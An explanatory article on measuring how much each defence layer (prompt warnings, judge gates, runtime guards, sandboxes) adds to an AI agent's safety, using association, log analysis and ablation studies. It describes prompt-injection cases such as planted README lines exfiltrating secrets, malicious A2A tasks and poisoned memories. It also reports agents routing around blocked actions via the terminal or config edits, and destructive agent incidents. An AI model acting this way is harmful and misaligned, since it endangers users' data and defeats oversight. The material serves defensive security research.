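# Attributing an AI agent's safety to its defence layers: association and causal decomposition

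## Defence layers, safety outcomes and three questions about them

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are software that lets it read files, send web requests, run commands or move money. It works in a loop, as described in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It sometimes looks up documents and reasons about a plan, and then writes a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and parameters. Another program executes the call. The result goes back into the model's context, the running text from which it produces its next step, and the loop repeats.

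An agent's context holds the developer's rules, the user's request and any content returned from web pages or files, with only textual separators between them. This makes the context the weak point, because a stranger who gets a sentence into a file may be able to steer the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the company's coding agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

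Developers put several layers of protection between an agent's inputs and its effects. Together, these layers form the agent's defence stack. Suppose a stack reduces the attack success rate from 40% to 4%. How much of that drop did each layer provide? The answer matters to anyone who wants to remove a slow or expensive layer or decide which one to strengthen. Most of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints. Many of these studies are small, and often the people who measured a system had also built it.

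### One injected instruction, four layers

A user might ask a coding agent to write a short status report and upload it to an approved reporting service. A README that the agent reads along the way might contain a planted instruction to add the project's environment file, which holds passwords and keys, to the upload. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, built their experiments around this kind of conflict. This is a difficult test because the harmful request and the legitimate one go to the same address.

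The planted line first meets the prompt layer, which consists of instructions or labels in the model's context that tell it to refuse or ignore such text. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google uses "spotlighting" in Chrome's browsing agent, which directs the model to prefer the user's and the system's instructions over anything on the page. Claude Code scans tool results and adds a warning to the context when one looks like a hijacking attempt. This layer works where the model has the README, the user's request and everything else in view. But it can only influence what the model proposes, and if the model still proposes the bad upload, nothing in the prompt will block the request. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's three criteria, an old computer security test for a mechanism that checks every access to a resource, and concludes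 that rules in the model's input fail all three by construction.

The next layer is the judge gate, a language model that reads the proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it. Designers may deliberately limit what the gate sees. Anthropic's gate reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's prose nor the tool results, so the README never reaches it. Chrome's gate receives only metadata about the proposed action. A planted instruction cannot reach such a gate directly, but *Ring-0 by Default* points out that the gate still reads the text of the action, which an attacker may have shaped. In the upload case, the gate has to detect that a request to an approved service carries something the user never asked to send, which is hard to judge. Anthropic's gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of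 52 real "overeager" actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

A runtime guard is code outside the model that checks a proposed tool call against rules before the call runs. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) gives the example of an agent with a limit of $100 per transaction that tries to charge $500. The guard blocks the charge. A sandbox would let it through because the network connection is permitted, and the payment would look ordinary to a screening model. (The example is an argument, not a measurement, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops this guard.) In the status report case, the guard's effect depends on which fields the rule covers. Singh and Srinivasa's rule covered only the destination, which was approved, so the guard let the secret through.

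The sandbox comes last and limits which files, processes and networks an executed action can reach. With the network off, the secret stays inside, and so does the status report. Singh and Srinivasa compare what the two non-model layers have to work with, as a claim about design that they keep apart from their results:

| Action | What the runtime guard can read | What the sandbox acts on |
|---|---|---|
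| Write to a file | The path as the call gives it | Write permissions on the mounted files |
| Web request to a service | The service's name and the body of the request | The network destination |
| Shell command | The command as text | Mounted files and the network boundary |

A guard can inspect the body of a request, which the sandbox cannot, but the sandbox still applies when a command hides which file it will access.

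The layers have no fixed order. *SafeHarness* (2026) puts its privilege check before its judge gate to reduce calls to an expensive model, and in Claude Code, fixed rules run before the gate and let most actions through without it. The same policy can also be placed in different layers. *AIRGuard* (2026), for example, compares a version that only states its policy in the prompt with one that enforces it in a guard.

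Papers use "runtime" and "layer" inconsistently. *AgentTrust* (2026) and *AgentWall* (2026) use "runtime" for a check on tool calls, Singh and Srinivasa write of a "runtime sandbox", and Uchibeke uses "runtime agent safety" to cover guards, sandboxes and screening models. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses "layer" for a part of the agent's architecture that someone might attack, such as its memory. *AGATE* (2026) uses it for places in a deployment: the model's context, the software that dispatches tool calls, and the host machine with its files and credentials.

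The term "judge" is more confusing, because evaluators also use language models as judges. A scoring judge labels a run as safe or unsafe after it has ended, so it does not protect the system. An error by a judge gate may let a password leave the machine, whereas an error by a scoring judge only makes the published number wrong. Some evaluations avoid scoring judges. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts, runs fixed checks on the state of the accounts after each run, such as whether money was transferred. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this approach as a way to avoid the unreliability of model-based scoring. Only one of the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tabulate relies on a language model to decide the result.

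### Attack success and benign utility

The main metric is usually the attack success rate, the share of test attacks recorded as achieving their goal. In *AgentDojo*, each test attack pairs a legitimate user task with an injected one. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes without an attack present.

A low attack success rate is easy to achieve if the agent doesn't have to be useful, since an agent that does nothing scores zero. Uchibeke ran a public contest in which players tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers, and none of the 879 attempts at the strictest level succeeded. The policy at that level granted the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, which appears to rule out legitimate payments as well. Singh and Srinivasa also saw no attack harm under their restrictive sandbox, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 benign runs in their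 first set of tasks and 12 of 24 in the second. Every failure that the sandbox added was an upload that never arrived. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a zero attack success rate under its default prompt but notes that the agent had often put off underspecified financial actions, so inaction explains part of the result.

Utility figures should be treated with the same suspicion. Wang and colleagues found that Progent, a rule-based runtime guard, had utility below 0.3 with GPT-4o-mini on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent has just read. In Progent's own evaluation on AgentDojo, as cited by Singh and Srinivasa, utility fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. The two evaluations used different models and different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference.

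### Three questions about the same run

For one test case, write the outcome as Y(p, s, r, j), with Y = 1 if the attack achieves its goal and Y = 0 if it does not. The letters stand for the prompt layer, the sandbox, the runtime guard and the judge gate, and each is 1 when the layer is on and 0 when it is off. Four switches have 2⁴ = 16 settings, so the case has sixteen values of Y, from Y(0,0,0,0) for the bare agent to Y(1,1,1,1) for the whole stack. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. A single run has one setting and shows one value; the other fifteen concern what would have happened, and that run's log does not contain them. The average of Y over all test cases under one setting is the attack success rate for that setting. (Models choose their words partly at random, so a rerun may end differently. Y can then stand for the probability that the attack succeeds.)

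In an invented case, the prompt layer and the sandbox are off throughout. The bare agent leaks the file, so Y(0,0,0,0) = 1. The guard alone would stop the leak, and so would the gate alone, so Y(0,0,1,0) = Y(0,0,0,1) = 0. With both on, Y(0,0,1,1) = 0, and the gate happens to act first.

Which layer acted in this run? The judge gate did. It blocked the call, and the guard never received it.

What would change if someone switched a layer on or off? When both layers are on, switching off either the gate or the guard changes nothing, because the other then catches the call. On an agent with neither layer, switching on either one prevents the leak.

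How does the total reduction divide among the layers? The two layers together prevent one leak. The leaks credited to them sum to zero if we measure each layer's effect by removing it while keeping the other, and to two if we measure it by adding that layer alone to the bare agent. Making the credits sum to one requires a further rule for sharing them, which the outcomes alone do not determine.

Papers use the word "contribution" for answers to all three questions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) attributes each decision to the layer that issues the final verdict, and so answers which layer acted. Replacing the trained classifier ahead of its judge gate with simple rules raises the share of actions the gate decides from 3.1% to 31.0%. Similarly, in Uchibeke's records, the guard had nothing to decide in 202 of 788 attempts at the contest's easiest level because the model never proposed a transfer. *AgentTriage*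 (2026), a system that works out which layer to repair after a failure, cautions that its ordering of layers is "not a probability or causal-confidence score".

The question about switching can have a quite different answer, as Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) illustrates. Yang had a rule layer and four judge gates each rate the same 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which were labelled "block". Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing new when added to any stack of three judges plus the original rules. Yang could calculate this from the ratings because every layer had rated every action separately. No agent was running, so the result doesn't show what an agent would have tried after a block.

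Some figures measure the whole stack, with the model, the scanner and the gate working together. For example, in August 2026 Simon Willison quoted Anthropic on his weblog as reporting that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. To calculate a total reduction that could be divided among the layers, we would also need results for the same attacks against the same models with the protections off.

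### What a causal reading assumes

An association is a difference in outcomes between runs or systems with and without a layer, whatever the cause. A layer's causal effect is the difference in outcomes between turning it on and turning it off while everything that doesn't depend on it stays the same. An analyst has to make several assumptions to interpret a measured difference as a causal effect.

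One assumption behind a causal reading is that the layers were set independently of the cases. In Uchibeke's contest, 74.6% of attempts succeeded at the most permissive level and 0% at the strictest, with the same model and interface. But players chose their own level, so Uchibeke calls the comparison observational. The strictest level drew more persistent attackers, so the comparison probably understates the guard's effect, but this is a guess about the players that random assignment would have made unnecessary.

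"On" and "off" must also each have a single meaning. Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox conditions include extra checks that can refuse a call before it reaches the sandbox, so switching the sandbox on or off changes two components at once. "Off" can mean either removing a stage or leaving it in place with a fixed verdict, a distinction made in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026).

There must be no carry-over from one run to the next, so Singh and Srinivasa gave each run its own container and a fresh fake secret. An agent that kept its memory between tests would violate this requirement. Within a session, carry-over is normal. Claude Code returns each denial to the agent, which looks for another path, and the session stops for human input after three denials in a row or twenty in total. The tool calls are therefore not separate trials, and it is safer to compare whole sessions.

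Finally, the data must include every combination of settings that the effect refers to. In their two main sets of runs, Singh and Srinivasa tested the agent with neither control, with the guard alone, with the sandbox alone, and with both controls plus a "mediator" that delivers approved requests from outside the sandbox. Neither set included both controls without the mediator. The uploads resumed in the combined condition and again included the secrets, but that condition added both the guard and a new delivery route to the sandbox-only condition.

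### Identification and sampling error

More runs can reduce the sampling error in these numbers, but they don't fix every problem. Anthropic's 17% miss rate rests on 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from roughly 9% to 30%. With a thousand such actions, the interval would shrink to two or three percentage points either side. Repeating the same few cases helps less than running the same number of new ones. Singh and Srinivasa, who ran each of their tasks twice per configuration, warn that their runs are not independent samples.

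An effect is identified if a design would reveal it given unlimited runs. Suppose a team tests only the bare agent and an agent with both guard and gate, and measures attack success rates of 40% and 4% with perfect precision. The guard alone might give 4%, with the gate doing nothing, or the gate alone might give 4%, with the guard doing nothing. Both possibilities produce the same two numbers, so more runs of the same two settings could not tell them apart. The design identifies the total effect of 36 percentage points but not the guard's share of it. Testing the guard alone would identify its effect on a bare agent. Subtracting that from the total would give the gate's effect on a bare agent only if the two effects are additive, which they are not in the invented case above, where either layer is enough.

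Yang found this kind of problem in real data. Two judge gates that each miss 10.5% of the actions they should block would both miss 1.1% of them if their errors were independent, but they both miss 5.2%. Some of the overlap may come from actions that are hard for any judge, and some from blind spots that the two models share. Yang's estimate of the part due to difficulty ranges from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how one measures difficulty and whether an escalation to a human counts as a miss. Yang calls the share "not identifiable". A larger set of actions would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which one to believe.

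## Reading logs and comparing deployed systems

Most teams that run an agent already have some evidence about its layers, because the software logs its decisions. Logs are easy to collect and describe the configuration people use, including its traffic, its stored memories and the rules added over time, most of which an experiment would leave out. They also show the order of events within a run, which engineers often need to fix a fault.

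*AgentTriage* diagnosed which layer to repair in a median time of between 6 and 12 milliseconds across five agent frameworks, without calling a language model. The extra evidence took up roughly 30 to 113 kilobytes per run. Anyone with the same log, policy and software version gets the same diagnosis.

Logs can show engineers how a model gets around a defence, which an attack success rate does not. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) recorded everything that passed between three agents and their models while another agent attacked them, and found that a blocked call often didn't end the attempt. When a rule in the agent hermes blocked a file write, the model wrote the file through the terminal. When the command allowlist in the agent openclaw stopped a command, the model edited the configuration file directly.

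Logs are good evidence for these purposes. It is a further step to read them as measurements of how much safety each layer provides.

### Shares of decisions

The simplest way to read a defence stack's logs is to count how many decisions each layer made. *Agent-Sentry* reports these counts for a stack with three layers. The first checks where each argument of a proposed action came from, such as the user's prompt or a stranger's email, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it on as ambiguous. The second, an allowlist, compares sensitive values, such as account numbers, with those from earlier legitimate runs, then either allows the action or passes it on. The third, a judge gate, decides the remaining cases.

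The system comes in two versions, one with a learned classifier as its first layer and one with rules built from hand-written detectors:

| | Learned first layer | Rule-based first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the first layer | 96.1% | 54.0% |
| Decisions by the allowlist | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Decisions by the judge gate | 3.1% | 31.0% |
| Attacks blocked by the stack | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Benign runs allowed by the stack | 96.4% | 89.3% |

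Both versions end in the same judge gate and processed the same recorded runs. The rules left far more cases to the gate, but the proportion of attacks blocked barely changed.

The share of actions the gate decides is the right number for estimating added delay. A judge call took 1.2 seconds on average and a typical run had two actions to check, so judging everything would add 2.4 seconds per run. Because the gate decided only 3.1% of actions, the average added delay was about 0.07 seconds per run.

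A layer's share of decisions is a poor measure of safety because it counts allowed actions as well as blocked ones. In the rule-based version, the allowlist made 15.0% of decisions but stopped no attacks, because it cannot block anything. It only reduces the number of judge calls. A layer's share also depends on the traffic. In the learned version, the gate decided 1.0% of the banking agent's actions but 15.0% of the shopping agent's, whose legitimate values often come from product results rather than from what the user typed.

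*Agent-Sentry* nevertheless concludes from the 3.1% that "overall performance therefore depends primarily on the structural layers", meaning the first two. The share can't support this, because the gate did about as well as the whole stack when it judged every action by itself, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of benign runs. The paper has other grounds for not relying on the gate, since those figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0% with an untuned prompt. It also has better evidence for the first two layers, which in the learned version blocked 96.3% of attacks without the gate, excluding runs they couldn't decide. The classifier and the gate therefore each catch nearly all the attacks in this test, and the classifier gets the credit in the log because it runs first.

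### First catch depends on order

A hypothetical case makes the problem exact. Suppose a team has 100 test attacks. The runtime guard can catch 80 of them and the judge gate can catch 90, with 75 in common. Then 5 attacks are within reach of the guard only, 15 are within reach of the gate only, and the remaining 5 are joint misses. The stack stops 75 + 5 + 15 = 95 attacks, and a log that credits the first layer to catch each one looks like this:

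| Order | Credited to the guard | Credited to the gate | Stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard first | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Gate first | 5 | 90 | 95 |

The share of stopped attacks credited to the guard drops from 84% to 5% without any change to the guard, because that share depends on the order in which the team arranged its layers.

Each of the four numbers still has a causal meaning if we assume that a block ends the case and that neither layer affects what the agent proposes. The first layer's credit is the number of attacks it would stop alone, and the last layer's is the number of extra attacks that would succeed without it. A guard-first log therefore shows that the guard alone would stop 80 attacks and that removing the gate would let 15 more succeed. It doesn't show how many attacks the gate would stop alone, because the gate never received the 80 that the guard stopped. Based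 on this log alone, that number could be anywhere from 15 to 95, and more traffic of the same kind would not narrow the range.

A team can close the gap by having both layers rate every action, as Yang's did, and recording both verdicts even when the first layer has blocked the call. The drawback is that the team has to run the judge calls that a guard-first order would have skipped.

The assumption that a block ends the case is also doubtful, because Han's models tried the terminal after a refused file write. A second attempt may take a form that only one of the two layers can catch. If the agent reacts differently to a refusal by the guard than to one by the gate, the order of the layers may change the total as well as the credit each layer receives.

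### Naming the layer where an attack stopped

An evaluator can look only at attacks, rather than counting all decisions, and record where each one stopped. Han does this with a method called GDA Measurement. In Han's test attack, a remote agent sends the target a task over A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other. The task persuades the target to install a program on its machine. The attacker then communicates directly with that program and uses it to steal decoy files, so the target's only real chance to stop the theft is to refuse the installation.

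Han ran three versions of the attack 20 times against each combination of three agents (hermes, openclaw and Claude Code) and five models, 900 runs in total. A gateway between the agent and the model recorded the full text of every exchange. A scoring judge then sorted each run twice into one of four classes, and people settled the 94 runs where its two verdicts differed or one was missing.

| Class | What happened | Layer credited | Runs |
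|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | Model | 451 (50.1%) |
| B | The model started on the harmful part and stopped of its own accord | Model | 124 (13.8%) |
| C | The model went through with it, but a control in the agent software blocked it | Agent software | 82 (9.1%) |
| D | The attacker obtained the data | None | 243 (27.0%) |

This is more useful than an attack success rate, which would be only the 27.0%. Two agents with the same success rate may need different repairs if one has a model that rarely refuses and the other has controls that rarely block. But the classes form a sequence, like the layers in the hypothetical case. The agent's controls can be credited only with blocking attacks that the model has accepted, so the 9.1% of all runs credited to them is about a quarter of the runs that got that far. In openclaw's 20 runs with the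 model kimi-k2.7-code and one version of the attack, the model never refused, yet no attack succeeded, which Han credits to openclaw's controls. The same controls would have scored zero if the model had refused in all 20 runs.

Logs can also give the model credit for protections that work through it. The hermes agent puts a warning label in front of messages from other agents, which makes the label part of the prompt layer. If the model refuses because of the label, the run is counted in class A and the model gets the credit. Han's table of classes lists such labels among the controls of class C, although in Han's experiments the label changed how often the model refused. Because the class records where the attack stopped, it can't distinguish a cautious model from an ordinary one that has just read a warning.

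*AgentTriage* instead uses the log to identify which layer was weak when an attack got through. It takes a policy that the evaluators fixed before the run and first determines what happened. If a control blocked the forbidden action, it names that control. If the agent attempted or completed the action, it applies six rules in a fixed order, one for each kind of protection: privilege and tool controls, checks on actions and outputs, checks on inputs, separation of trusted from untrusted sources, memory guards, and human confirmation. A rule fires only if the policy called for that protection and the log contains the required evidence that it failed. The first two rules to fire identify the primary and secondary layers to repair. If none fires, the system reports that the evidence is insufficient.

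In one test run, the agent Goose received an untrusted request to write to a protected file and carried it out. The rule on privileges did not fire, because the agent had permission to write files elsewhere. The rule on actions fired because nothing blocked the write, and the rule on inputs fired because nothing stopped the request. The diagnosis was to repair the action check before the input check. If the designers had ranked input checks above action checks, the same log would have produced the reverse order. Either repair might have prevented the write, but it is impossible to tell which from the log.

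The fixed order is a sensible convention that keeps two engineers from arguing about the same incident. The evaluation compared its labels with those of human annotators who read the same evidence, using 30 cases in which the agent had attempted or completed a forbidden action. Its labels scored 0.833 on macro-F1 (a measure of agreement that weights every label equally and has a maximum of 1), with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.93. The evaluation did not test whether the named repair would have prevented the failure, which would require making the repair and running the case again.

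### Comparing agents that differ in many ways

Logs come from one system at a time. Comparisons between systems that have a layer and systems that don't can be confounded, meaning that something other than the layer differs between the systems and also influences the outcome. Products usually differ in model, prompt and tools all at once, and any of these may affect how attacks end. For example, a developer who writes a warning label may well have written stricter tool rules too.

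Han's comparison is better than most because every agent ran with the same five models and faced the same attacks. Attacks succeeded in 12.0% of runs against hermes, 24.0% against openclaw and 45.0% against Claude Code. The difference between hermes and Claude Code has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, so sampling noise can hardly explain it, even allowing for Han's caution that runs on the same agent are not fully independent. But the p-value doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations. The models refused less often in openclaw than in Claude Code (35.0% against 46.0%), yet fewer attacks on openclaw succeeded, which suggests that more than one component affected the results.

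The agents differed most when the attack asked the target to install a malicious tool and the model was deepseek-v4-pro. Under hermes, the model refused in all 20 runs, while under the other two agents the attack succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs. The model and the attack were the same, so the difference must come from the rest of the agent or from how the test treated it.

The logs showed that Hermes told the model to treat the message as untrusted, openclaw only noted that it had arrived over A2A, and Claude Code added nothing. This difference is a plausible explanation, and finding it was a good use of logs, but the agents also differed in other ways. Claude Code has no A2A support of its own, so it received the messages through an added endpoint. Hermes loads a new tool only after a restart, which added a step to the test. In a follow-up study, *The Envelope Layer* (2026), Han acknowledges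 that the choice of agent changes A2A support, control mechanisms, prompt templates and memory storage together, and that the comparison shows only their joint effect.

Some larger comparisons found that the agent software made little difference. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, cites *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which attributed 0.5% of the variance across 60,112 evaluations to the software around the model and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gap between hermes and Claude Code, because a line of text that matters a great deal for one kind of attack may barely change an average over many benchmarks. The finding is still a reason not to rank agents in general by one family of attacks, and Han recommends stating the effects of agent software only for the subset of conditions in which they appear.

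### Turning the comparison into an experiment

To test the explanation, Han kept hermes, the model and the attack fixed and changed only the label, removing the warning and describing the message as "a routine peer message". Over 20 runs, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 60%. Because the rest of the agent stayed the same, this comparison supports a causal claim, unlike the difference between agents.

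Han also tried labels on two other channels, again with hermes, deepseek-v4-pro and 20 runs per condition. With the malicious tool already installed, the attack succeeded in 95% of runs. When Han labelled the tool as unaudited, the model refused every time. A planted memory of an earlier successful attack raised the success rate from 0% to 35%, and marking the memory as unverified brought refusals back to 100%.

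Han describes the first experiment, which found the 60-point effect, as removing the label. But hermes still had a label, and the new text may have reassured the model. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a mild reassurance, and the result for an agent with no label might fall between the two or outside that range. With 20 runs, a standard 95% interval around the 60% is about 39% to 78%.

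Han also chose this combination of attack and model, out of fifteen, because its results differed most between hermes and the other two agents. Choosing an extreme case makes an effect easy to see, but such a case is a bad guide to the typical one. In the follow-up, *The Envelope Layer*, Han tested a strong label, taken from hermes, and a weak one, which only named the channel, in all three agents with all five models. For deepseek-v4-pro, the model chosen in the first study, switching from the weak label to the strong one reduced the share of runs in which the model did not refuse outright from 76.7% to 10.0%, or by 67 percentage points. For the other four models, the reduction was between 20 and 33 points.

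The follow-up still supports the basic finding, with broader evidence. With 100 runs per condition, the attack success rate on openclaw was 73% in its native state, 49% with the weak label and 18% with the strong one. On Claude Code, the rates were 68%, 32% and 2%. The strong condition also added a statement to the system prompt, so its results measure the combined effect of the label and the statement.

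The native-state figures also varied between studies. In the first study, the same attack succeeded in 35% of runs on openclaw in its native state. When Han repeated the measurement for the follow-up, the figure was 73%, although nobody had deliberately changed the agent's defences. Possible reasons include unannounced updates by the model providers and a lower limit on output length for one of the models. This 38-point shift is as large as many of the effects people hope to find in logs. If a team had changed a defence layer between the two measurements, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the shift to that layer. The shift also weakens the first label experiment, which took its baseline from earlier runs.

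Han responded with a smaller experiment of 120 runs on a single day, interleaving unlabelled and weakly labelled runs so that a change at a provider would affect both. The unlabelled agents again did worse, so drift over time doesn't explain the direction of the label's effect. But the experiment covered only the weak label, so we can't tell from it how much of the strong label's larger effect came from drift.

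Even with timing controlled, the label's effect depended on the rest of the context. Han had the attacker add a forged line claiming that the message came directly from the user. On Claude Code with the strong label, the share of runs without an outright refusal rose from 13% to 52%. On openclaw, it fell from 28% to 23%, a difference that could be noise.

Memory mattered even more. In 20 runs per condition with deepseek-v4-pro, Claude Code with the strong label failed to refuse in 10% of runs when it had no relevant memory, in 80% when it remembered a successful attack and in none when it remembered a failed one. Two installations of the same product, with the same label and model, could give very different results because of what each had done before. An analyst who compared deployed systems without recording their memories would miss this effect. The analyst also couldn't apply a standard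 correction for memory, because its influence varied by model. In Han's third study, a warning on a malicious tool conflicted with a memory approving the tool. The warning could prevail with one model, but the memory dominated with two others.

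## Switching layers off one at a time

In an ablation, the team runs the same system on the same attacks twice, once with a layer and once without it. Like Han's label experiment, this is an intervention, because the team changes only one thing.

If a judge call delays every action, the agent's operator will want to know what would go wrong in this system if the judge gate were removed and the other layers stayed as they are. The most direct way to find out is ablation, which means running the system without the gate. The same runs show how many legitimate tasks the gate has been blocking.

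*SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a privacy filter with three detectors that look for personal details in prompts. Its ablation reports results for four combinations of detectors, all calculated from the logs of one run with every detector active. This saves time, but it assumes that each detector would have found the same details without the others, which a real ablation would test. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) plans real ablations of three layers to isolate their "causal contributions", but leaves the full study to future work. A fourth layer in that system can't be switched off through the software's settings because it operates inside the data store.

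### Three designs and what they estimate

Researchers use three designs under the name of ablation. Let Y now stand for the attack success rate under a setting, with the switches in the same order as before: prompt layer, sandbox, runtime guard, judge gate. For the runtime guard, the designs make these comparisons:

| Design | Comparison | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Y(1,1,0,1) − Y(1,1,1,1) | The rise in attack success when the guard leaves the full stack |
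| One layer alone | Y(0,0,0,0) − Y(0,0,1,0) | The fall when a bare agent gains the guard |
| Cumulative addition | Y(1,1,0,0) − Y(1,1,1,0) | The fall when the guard joins the layers added before it |

With four layers, each design needs only five of the sixteen possible settings. All three can estimate causal effects, but they estimate different ones. In the previous section's hypothetical case of 100 attacks, the guard stops 80 when it is the only layer, while removing it from the stack lets only 5 more succeed.

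The leave-one-out design matches the operator's question. *Spider-Sense* (2026) applied it to a defence that checks for risks at four stages of an agent's run. Removing the check at any one stage raised attack success, and removing the action-stage check raised it by 29.9 points. This is good evidence that none of the four checks was redundant on these attacks. But the 29.9 points are not the action check's share of the total protection. If stopping an attack takes two checks working together, removing either one lets the attack through, so the attack counts towards the effects of both. Leave-one-out effects can therefore add up to more than the effect of the whole stack. They can also add up to less.

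Small leave-one-out effects are harder to interpret. *ADR* (2026) tested a system that detects attacks on companies' agents, using 302 tasks, of which 42 were malicious. The full system detected 28 of the 42, a recall of 0.667. Recall fell to 0.571 (24 of 42) without source-code inspection, but rose slightly to 0.675 without the policy check. *ADR* attributes this rise to the benchmark, where most attacks are obvious enough to detect without consulting a policy. The policy check might still matter for other attacks, or if another component failed. The counts are also small enough for a few missing cases to affect the comparison. No whole number of detections out of 42 gives 0.675, but 27 out of 40 does, so two cases may have dropped out of that run. If so, the system without the policy check detected one attack fewer than the full system, and its recall was higher only because the denominator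 was smaller.

A layer with little effect on safety may still be worth having. In *Spider-Sense*, a fast similarity check screens cases before a slower analysis. Removing the fast check left safety largely intact but made the system much less efficient.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested an output filter both alone and by leave-one-out. The filter blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had another model attack it, rewriting its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten. With no defence, the attacker soon extracted the entire prompt. With only the filter, it extracted nothing in three runs of 500 rounds. Removing the filter from a stack with five other defences produced 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where each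 secret counts for 0.3, so none of the 23 contained a secret.

The filter's effect was very large on a bare chatbot and about half a percentage point in the full stack. The first figure applies to an operator with no defences, and the second to one who already has the other five. The evidence has weaknesses. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The attacker adapted separately to each configuration, so the attacks were not the same. The scoring also searched for exact text, much as the filter did, so both could have missed a paraphrased leak.

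Adding layers cumulatively is appealing because their effects always sum to the total. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested 847 attacks on systems that look up documents before they answer, using seven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The attack success rate fell from 73.2% to 41.0% with a content filter, to 23.4% when they added instructions and delimiters in the prompt, and to 8.7% when they also checked the model's responses. The three reductions are 32.2, 17.6 and 14.7 percentage points.

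The content filter is given the most credit partly because it was added first. The response check is given the least, although it stopped 63% of the attacks that were still succeeding when it was added, compared with 44% for the filter. Adding the layers in another order could have changed all three figures. Shapley values average over every order, but calculating them would require more combinations than these four. Ramakrishnan and Balaji conclude that no single mechanism gives acceptable protection, but the content filter is the only one they tested alone.

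Cumulative addition can also leave the later layers with no attacks to stop. *MutMem* (2026) tested protections for an agent's stored memory after an attacker had added poisoned entries. Without the protections, the agent's search selected poison for 94 of 100 targets. Adding a signed label to each stored entry reduced this to zero. The next layer, a detector, ran but changed nothing. The last layer, which withholds suspicious entries, had no poison left to withhold, so *MutMem* reports that the test "supplies no efficacy estimate" for it. A table of cumulative reductions would show zero for both later layers, even though the withholding layer was never tested against poison.

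Readers also need to know which design a study used. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares a server without defences, one with a refusal filter, one with limits on resource use, and one with both of these plus two further controls. The paper corrects an earlier description of this design as a "cumulative chain", because the server with resource limits has no refusal filter. A reader who relied on the earlier description would mistake the difference between the second and third servers' results for the effect of adding resource limits to the filter.

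### A sandbox switched on and off

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested eight versions of a control system for an agent that can run commands on a Windows machine. The versions become stricter step by step, but Jing uses causal language for only two of the steps, because each of the others changes several mechanisms at once.

One of the two steps adds the operating system's sandbox behind a policy gate made of fixed rules, which makes the gate a runtime guard. Of 117 attack commands that could run, the version without the sandbox permitted 36 (30.8%) and the version with it permitted 9 (7.7%). The sandbox changed the outcome of 27 attacks, all from permitted to refused. It also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, while the policy gate refused none.

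The 7.7% comes from a behavioural model, a set of assumptions about what the sandbox would block. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attack commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 took effect, or 7.6%. The close match with 7.7% is misleading, because the model had predicted that 5 of the 94 commands would take effect, and none of them was among the 5 that did. On the same 66 commands, it predicted a rate of 3.0%. The model assumed, for example, that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deleting there, but a command deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the file was on a different disk volume.

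Jing then ran the commands in matched pairs with the real sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 pairs (51.1%), the command failed with the sandbox on and ran with it off, and the reverse never happened. This is much better evidence that the sandbox stops attacks than the behavioural model provides. But it doesn't confirm the 23-point reduction, which measures what the sandbox adds behind the policy gate. The paired runs used the sandbox's own test runner, and none of the outcomes Jing lists is a refusal by the policy gate, so the 51.1% seems closer to the effect of the sandbox alone. The "off" setting also removed an approval requirement, so the paired runs differed by slightly more than the sandbox.

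Switching off a real safety layer can let attacks cause damage during the test. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and excluded six commands that could still have reached the live system. An ablation like this needs a disposable system that attacks can damage, or it has to leave out some of the attacks for which the layer matters most.

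The other single-mechanism step adds a check that a file about to run is identical to the one approved. The success rate of the 117 attack commands stayed at 30.8%. But in another set of tests, in which someone tampers with a file or an approval, the check raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An ablation limited to the attack commands would have made the check look useless.

### What "off" means in a chain of filters

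When Jing's sandbox is off, commands run without its restrictions. It is less obvious what "off" means for a stage in the middle of a chain of filters, especially one that receives only the cases earlier stages couldn't decide. Someone has to choose what happens to those cases when the stage is switched off.

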